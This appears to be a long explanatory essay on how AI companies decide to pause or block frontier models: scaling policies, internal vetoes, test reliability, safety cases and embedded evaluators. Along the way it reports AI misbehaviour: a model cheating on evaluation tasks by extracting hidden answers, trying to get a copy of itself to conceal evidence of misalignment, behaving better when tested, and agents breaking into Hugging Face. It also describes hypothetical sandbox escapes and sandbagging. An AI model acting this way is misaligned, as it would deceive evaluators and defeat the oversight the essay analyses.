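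In February, Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building an internal method for getting past its filters on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had met it, and missing it wouldn't have stopped a model.

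Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern only "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

In one case, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument too. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

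That leaves out the case Anthropic worries about most, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. In that case, the company promises only to "strongly consider pausing". If it sees a competitor adopt a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

The threshold is high and hard to measure. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings two years' progress, and automation is plausibly a major cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement in the effective scale of training, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold improvement, because the gains multiply.

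METR's autumn estimate of how much Anthropic had sped up sounds close to this threshold, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has reached it. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, not just well-specified tasks, and its baseline is the pace of progress before AI contributed much to the research. In July Anthropic also specified that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. It reasonably explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and that AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere needn't lead to that. But neither promise to delay applies until the threshold is met, and Anthropic can redefine it as its models get closer.

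### Four more revisions and an unrequired delay

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company might pause even where it hadn't promised to. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to give a completely unredacted report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some information. The change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important.

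EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its Roadmap of 19 October to write a policy on how fast AI development should go, to complement its rules about dangerous models. By the end of November, it had introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. At the same time, it announced a six-week pretraining delay, which Amodei described as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular safety risk. So no threshold required the delay, which came nine months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to delay training.

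### The defence and the complaint

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

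Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't neutral, though he was also revising an idea he had helped invent. His most interesting argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds could have obliged Anthropic to stop, potentially for years, because it saw no quick way to protect its weights from a determined state. The people assessing a model were therefore under great pressure to find that it hadn't crossed the threshold. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

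Karnofsky also doubted that one company pausing alone would persuade anybody. In May 2025 Anthropic had tightened its protections against the misuse of biology because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a costly randomised trial, it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A company that stopped work on such evidence might only convince people that it was raising a false alarm. Karnofsky had never seen the policies as a way to bring about a long voluntary pause, and thought they did more good by giving staff ambitious but achievable targets.

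Many people had understood the promise differently. One critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold them to it. Others complained that people had made career decisions based on it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression, though he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic let people think the promise was binding, when the exception for competitors had made it conditional from the start.

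The complaint resurfaced in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the new policy among the Anthropic conduct that troubled him. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including delaying its model Mythos and setting very strict filters on biology. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were real. The decisions are evidence of how Anthropic's current leaders behave, but an employee who joined because of a written promise wanted something that would hold whoever was in charge.

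Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more favourable as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the existing danger even when they added a lot. They still fault the company for offering too little in return. It could, for example, have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's consent before releasing models above a certain level. They also thought a company with this view of competition should campaign harder for regulation, which Amodei has since done.

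The case for candour is persuasive, but the argument about pressure doesn't fully support Karnofsky's conclusion. When a rule would hurt the people who apply it, they have a reason to avoid finding that it applies. Anthropic solved this problem by dropping its promise to stop. It could instead have kept the promise and let someone who wouldn't be hurt by a stop, such as an outside evaluator, decide whether the rule applied.

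### A rule that its author can rewrite

A company can rewrite its own policy, but doing so costs it money. In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster, a short delay would leave the company $1.7 billion worse off. If it had publicly promised to wait, and breaking that promise would cost it $3 billion in lost recruits, customers and goodwill, waiting would be $1.3 billion cheaper than going ahead.

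If the safeguards would take two years and the delay would cost $100 billion, the same promise is far too weak. Removing the entire 1% risk would save the company only $0.5 billion, and breaking its word would cost it $3 billion, so rewriting the rule is much cheaper than keeping it. In the notation used before, the company keeps its promise only if *s* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* + *B* is greater than the cost of the delay, where *B* is the cost of breaking its word. A longer delay costs much more, while *B* may hardly change.

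The record so far is short, but it fits this. OpenAI's two stated reasons for its two-week pause in August were the evidence that Astra might be Critical and the Hugging Face incident. Karnofsky hadn't expected this sort of policy to make any frontier company stop for a significant time, and two weeks doesn't really prove him wrong. Anthropic abandoned the rule that might have required it to stop for years.

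Companies can also reduce the damage from dropping a commitment by choosing when to drop it. Karnofsky argued that changing the policy early was more honest than waiting until a model was about to cross a threshold, and that a last-minute change would have sent a worse signal to other developers. He is probably right on both points, but a company that always follows this advice will withdraw each demanding promise before anyone can see whether it would have kept it.

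The better evidence for these policies is the work they prompt before a model reaches a threshold. Karnofsky credits the old RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers, engineers and the people who deal with customers had to cooperate on work that many of them wouldn't otherwise have put first, and something like a public deadline got them to do it. Even so, in May 2025, the month it put the stronger protections into effect, Anthropic narrowed the associated security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of outside users, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model.

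A law could deter a company from breaking its promises, but only the promises it puts in the document the law covers. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. Calvin calls it weaker than the RSP and says nothing in it binds the company on internal deployment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that companies will write one set of rules for regulators and another that they mean. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the worst risks and handle other duties elsewhere.

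Anthropic can easily change its RSP. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose an amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Requiring six months' notice before any change that weakens a promise would burden the company little while no model was near a threshold, but it would matter a great deal once a model was close, because the old rule would still apply to that model.

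## Who inside a company can stop a model

A stopping rule works only if somebody applies it, usually against the wishes of colleagues who have spent months preparing a launch. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is one of the best-documented failures to stop a launch. Engineers tried to stop it the night before, but it went ahead on 28 January 1986, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

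### The objection to Challenger's launch

Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson were engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. With the forecast below freezing, the two engineers warned NASA by teleconference that cold rubber might not seal in time. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

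Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, thought the data were inconclusive and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy was appalled by the recommendation but said he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol therefore had a veto. Its managers asked for a few minutes to talk in private, during which a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then gave up the veto and approved the launch, while the engineers still objected.

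Lund later told the presidential commission on the accident that contractors normally had to prove they were ready to fly, but that night his team had to prove that the boosters would fail, and it couldn't. The evidence was stronger than anyone in the meeting realised, because nobody that evening had compared the flights with seal damage to those without it. The commission found heat damage to the seals on every flight launched below 61°F, but on only 4 of the 21 launched at 61°F or above.

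An independent safety official with the power to stop the Challenger launch would have needed to be in the meeting, and nobody had invited one. The official would also have needed the full flight records, time to analyse them and direct access to the senior NASA officials who gave final approval without hearing of the objection. The official's job would have had to be independent of Thiokol and the launch schedule. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. After the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

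Above all, the launch should have required that official's approval, so that it could not go ahead while there was doubt. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI applies the rule to all reinforcement learning and testing that gives tools to its more capable models. However, the people involved in a release decision have much more at stake than an engineer pausing a single run.

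### Following Larch through three companies

Suppose Larch, the imaginary model from earlier, has crossed a capability threshold and its developer wants to release it. The bodies that could object have quite different powers.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | Test results and proposed safeguards | Advise |
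| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Safety reviews, and through its chair the company board's papers | Halt a release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Assessments of the model and its safeguards | Withhold one of two required approvals |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Risk Reports | Replace most of the board |
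| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Google's management | Safety cases and plans for responding to a risk | Reject a safety case |

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether Larch's safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. Altman or someone he designates then decides. The group's members are employees who can be replaced, so they can't resist the leadership for long.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can stop a model. It is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Much of its formal power comes from commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. In return, they let OpenAI turn the business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The directors of such a company must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

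The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains the same commitments. As written, this is the strongest internal veto at any of the three companies.

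The agreements are less clear about decisions before release. The committee oversees the development and deployment of models, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. But the memorandum expressly allows it to halt only releases, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract. So outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a training run. They also can't tell whether a launch has to wait for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee intervenes. OpenAI must tell California before materially changing the committee's authority. The state has no explicit right to block the change, though it could take OpenAI to court for breaking the agreement.

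The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and had delayed others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who monitor OpenAI's compliance, considers this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. They may have lasted a few days or several months, which greatly affects how much they show about the committee's power.

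A bigger problem is that the committee may not know enough. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and receives board papers and additional safety information. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone told the committee. Because the committee reviews finished models before launch, it could easily miss a decision to continue a test, however strong its formal powers.

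The committee also depends on technical work by employees of the company it oversees. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The committee is also less independent than it looks. The nonprofit's board can change the committee's membership, and nine of that board's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critical website *OpenAI Report Card*. The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined the board and the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. That makes him unlikely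 to be an ally of management, but his colleagues could outvote him, and most of them also have duties to a company that wants to sell its models.

At Anthropic, Larch would need approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the company's safety policy. Requiring two approvals is useful if the two people have different interests. But Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is a co-founder, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts his holding at about 242 million shares. He and the chief executive could both lose a great deal of money from a long delay, though that doesn't show Kaplan would approve a dangerous model.

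The board can overrule them, and it has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Companies in Narasimhan's industry are used to waiting for approval, though neither man is an AI researcher.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct control over a release. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. They can elect and remove a majority of the board's directors, but they have no general power to halt a release. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, they can't dismiss Amodei directly either. To stop Larch against his wishes, they would have to persuade the board, or replace enough directors and wait for the new ones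 to act. A company can launch a model in less time than that, so the trust is better able to change who makes later decisions than to stop an imminent launch.

Google DeepMind's framework gives decisions to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, and its Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs are also company executives. A third council sits in Google itself. If Larch had crossed one of the framework's thresholds, the responsible council would have to accept a safety case before general release, which gives it a veto within the company. But the members work for Google, and no outside trustee or agreement with a regulator protects them if management disagrees. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. Google might still follow its councils'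 advice, since one disastrous model could damage its other businesses, but the decision to hold the model back would then be Google's.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had even more formal power than its safety committee has now. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had no duty to increase investors' profits, and the investors had no vote, but Altman was chief executive again five days later.

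Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes Altman's return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them held equity in OpenAI, which was worth over $80 billion and whose value would have collapsed if everyone had left. Employees also had motives besides money. One who had worked on safety later testified that she had thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

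The dispute was about trust in Altman rather than blocking a particular model, but safety reviews were part of the background. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* covered depositions from both women in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened with the model.

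The board had the authority to remove Altman but couldn't make anyone keep working without him. It had also given staff little explanation and no warning, which left them to choose between a popular chief executive and directors most of them hardly knew. A committee that delays one model asks much less of staff, because nobody loses their job and the shares keep most of their value. That may be why Kolter met no resistance. His experience suggests that staff and investors will accept modest delays, but the 2023 crisis suggests that they can defeat a board whose decision threatens the company. A halt of several years would be much more like the 2023 crisis.

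In the days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried clients and investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The two companies' structures do differ, but Anthropic's trustees, like OpenAI's board, can't force anyone to stay, and Anthropic's employees would have the same reasons as OpenAI's to resist a decision that destroyed their company's value.

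### Profit, purpose and the stock market

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

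Directors have wide discretion over that balance. They could defend delaying Larch, at a cost of $2 billion, as serving the public purpose, or defend releasing it as benefiting shareholders or patients and businesses. Delaware courts will accept either choice as long as the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a choice that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue the directors for getting the balance wrong, so people harmed by the model can't.

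OpenAI's commitment to consider only its mission on safety questions is stricter, because it excludes shareholders' financial interests. But a director could still vote for release over delay based on the mission alone, if they sincerely believed that the model would cure diseases.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the board balances its obligations. Bringing such a case against a private company requires at least 2% of the shares, which would be $26 billion worth in a company valued at $1.3 trillion, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed company. Shareholders could accuse the board of neglecting safety, but the case would be hard to win because courts defer to directors.

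Public investors gained very little control. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders normally decide how to use that share by majority, with one vote each, so Amodei doesn't control it alone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the arrangement starts to wind down once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors after that.

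In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He also thinks the trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right about the voting rules, the listing has protected the founders' ability to stop a model over investors' objections, but has done little to help anyone else stop a model the founders want to launch. How reassuring this is depends on how far one trusts the seven founders, whose wealth is tied to the company.

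Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that it could not assure investors that it would achieve its purpose. According to NDTV Profit, it cautioned that pursuing that purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. These warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that a delay surprised them, but they don't commit Anthropic to delaying anything.

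Mowshowitz read the filing as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay, so going public didn't stop it from delaying briefly on its own initiative. But share prices can put pressure on a company even when shareholders can't outvote its founders, and employees can now see from minute to minute how a decision affects their savings. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News.

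### What makes a veto hold

An internal veto is strongest when a launch requires approval from someone with no stake in it. Then a late report, an unanswered question or an ambiguous test delays the launch by default. Anthropic requires two approvals, but they come from people with a stake in the launch. The members of OpenAI's committee have less of a stake, and publishing its contract would show whether launches must wait for their approval.

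Whoever holds the veto also needs protection from the people they might overrule. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that the company can't dismiss the holder without giving its reasons to an attorney general or another outsider. The holder also needs their own technical staff, with access to internal models and incident records as well as the finished product. Cost is a poor reason not to provide that staff, since Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and a team of 20 specialists would cost a tiny fraction of that.

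Too much independence is also a problem, because the veto holder may feel the same pressure as a regulator to refuse too often. Limiting the veto to severe dangers, and making each refusal expire after a month unless the holder renews it with written reasons, would reduce that risk while leaving time to investigate.

Staff are also more likely to accept a refusal if they knew the rule beforehand and can see the evidence. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because its greater persistence had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). She gave employees and investors a much fuller explanation than the board had in 2023. Even so, a good explanation is more likely to delay a model by a few weeks than by a few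 years, because no committee can stop a company's researchers from leaving for a competitor that is still building.

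## The evidence a refusal rests on

Anyone deciding whether to stop Larch needs to know what the model can do, whether it might do harm unprompted, and how well its safeguards would work. Testers must infer this from a few weeks of trials, and the results are sometimes wrong.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. So 170 models fail, and only 80 of them, about 47%, are dangerous. Of the 830 that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4%.

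Society should delay a model that fails this test, even though the company could truthfully say that the model is probably harmless. In the earlier example, a delay cost $2 billion and saved society $30 billion on average if the model was flawed. Delay is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 2/30, or about 6.7%. That chance is 47% for a model that fails the test and 2.4% for one that passes, so society should release the models that pass.

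Now suppose that some dangerous models recognise when they are being tested and behave better than in real use, so the test catches only 40% of the dangerous ones. Of the 870 models that pass, 60 are dangerous, or about 6.9%. That is just over the limit, so society should delay the models that pass as well. The test still catches 40 dangerous models, but its result no longer changes the decision.

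Suppose a share *p* of models is dangerous, and the test catches a share *s* of the dangerous models and wrongly flags a share *f* of the models that are not dangerous. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is then *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]. The table keeps *f* at 10%.

| Models that are dangerous | Dangerous models caught | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
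|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 40% | 31% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 89% | 18% |

Nobody knows the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous (the first column), and it matters as much as the quality of the test. Someone who thinks 1% of models are dangerous and someone who thinks half are will disagree widely about how likely a model that fails the test is to be dangerous. With the losses assumed above, both should still delay that model, though the first person only just. They would disagree about a model that passes, which the second would still want to hold back.

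A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two tests' errors are independent, only four models in 1,000 are dangerous and pass both, and a model that passes both has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. If the same 20 dangerous models pass both tests, the second pass adds no information. A developer that has already run five similar tests would therefore learn more from another kind of evidence, such as records of the model's behavior during training, than from a sixth test.

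### Three scores for one model

These sums assume that testers know a model's score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and couldn't settle on a score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

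GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

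| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, as the tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. A company that had promised to stop at 40 hours could continue under METR's usual method but would have to stop under either of the others, so a stopping rule based on a test needs to specify how to score cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether a model can do a programmer's job as instructed. But if the worry is hacking, the cheating may be the most informative part of the test, because finding and exploiting a hidden flaw is the ability people fear.

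METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was reasonable, but it relied partly on the company's own figures.

The prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change how often a model cheats. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources were available and how they checked the results. With those details, another team can find out whether a surprising score came from the model or from the setup.

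Good behaviour is even harder to measure than ability. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and told METR about it, because a company that catches small deceptions is more likely to catch large ones. But METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A clean record could therefore mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which through traditional testing before release, and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

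### Making the developer prove it

If tests leave this much doubt, it matters a great deal who has to resolve it. A safety case makes that the developer's job. Feakins and colleagues trace the method to other industries in which accidents can kill people. In *Building safety and risk*, Harbottle says a good safety case is made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The claims state what the developer believes about the system, the evidence consists of test results and records, and the arguments explain why the evidence is good enough to support the claims.

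Larch's developer might claim that the model won't break into anyone else's computers during its next training run. It could support that with three smaller claims:

- Larch can't reach the internet. A team spent two weeks trying to get an earlier copy out and failed.
- If Larch did get out, the monitoring system would notice within a minute. Engineers staged 100 escapes and the system raised the alarm in 98.
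- Staff could then stop the run before Larch did any damage. They managed it in every drill.

Suppose the developer puts the chance of an escape at 1 in 20 and the chance that the monitors miss it at 1 in 50. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 1,000. A good reviewer would ask whether they are independent. If Larch could escape through the same server that stores the monitors' records, one flaw might defeat both safeguards, and the chance could be close to 1 in 20. The reviewer should also ask who designed the 100 staged escapes, because Larch might escape in a way the designers did not test.

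In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for a harder situation, in which a developer can't rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe, or that the model could deliberately do badly on tests and undermine monitoring. The two-week escape attempt would then prove little, since Larch might have failed on purpose. The developer would have to show that its safeguards would hold against a model trying to beat them.

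OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI made the proposal on 28 September 2026, as news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on tests of honesty and of staying within its authority. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and admits that the documentation can't yet be as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants.

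The guidelines cover how a developer trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists details such as tamper-proof records of what AI agents did, alerts that can pause a run automatically, and thresholds for blocking a model that recognises when it is being tested. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't settle whether staff or customers could use the finished model.

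In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz discusses guidelines that would require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to all approve a run. He would add the board and some technical staff, to avoid leaving every veto at one level of management. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if the safeguards prevented it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguards. He calls the guidelines a good list, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

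By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. Twelve days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting by proving that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

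Others doubt that any company could produce a convincing case in time. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a system in which a company must persuade outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, or halt development until it has answered their concerns. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. With no clear standard and strong pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve weak cases, and companies would carry on much as before. He also thinks that blocking dangerous deployments may come too late, because stopping at the last moment leaves no room for error.

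Westover mainly fears that auditors wouldn't apply the rule strictly. If they did, his first objection would be a reason to expect long halts, because a company that couldn't make its case couldn't deploy its model. The history of safety cases partly supports him. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the inquiry found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. Harbottle, who served as an army helicopter pilot in those years, remembers safety in the industry as "pretty much a paper-work exercise".

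Short gaps between releases make this worse. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders could hardly check a serious safety case in that time, let alone send it back for more evidence. The method will work only if developers are prepared to wait for the answer. The cliff objection is weaker against OpenAI's version, which applies during training, but a run already under way may have made the model dangerous before anyone reviews the documents.

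### Examiners with a desk in the building

A safety case is only as reliable as the evidence the company chooses to include. Larch might pass every test in the file because engineers reran the worst one until it passed, and an outsider who saw only the file would not know. Embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee, could find out.

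In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei has since proposed making embedded evaluators part of any federal law on frontier AI.

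In October, Anthropic gave details of METR's access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and gave up the right to block METR's assessments of its models, incidents and practices. Other evaluators have less access. Those on a middle tier can also publish without permission, but those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish.

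OpenAI began with a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one person to examine the company's internal monitoring (CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

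| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Two people | Six people |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Selected models, training data, test results and researchers |
| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
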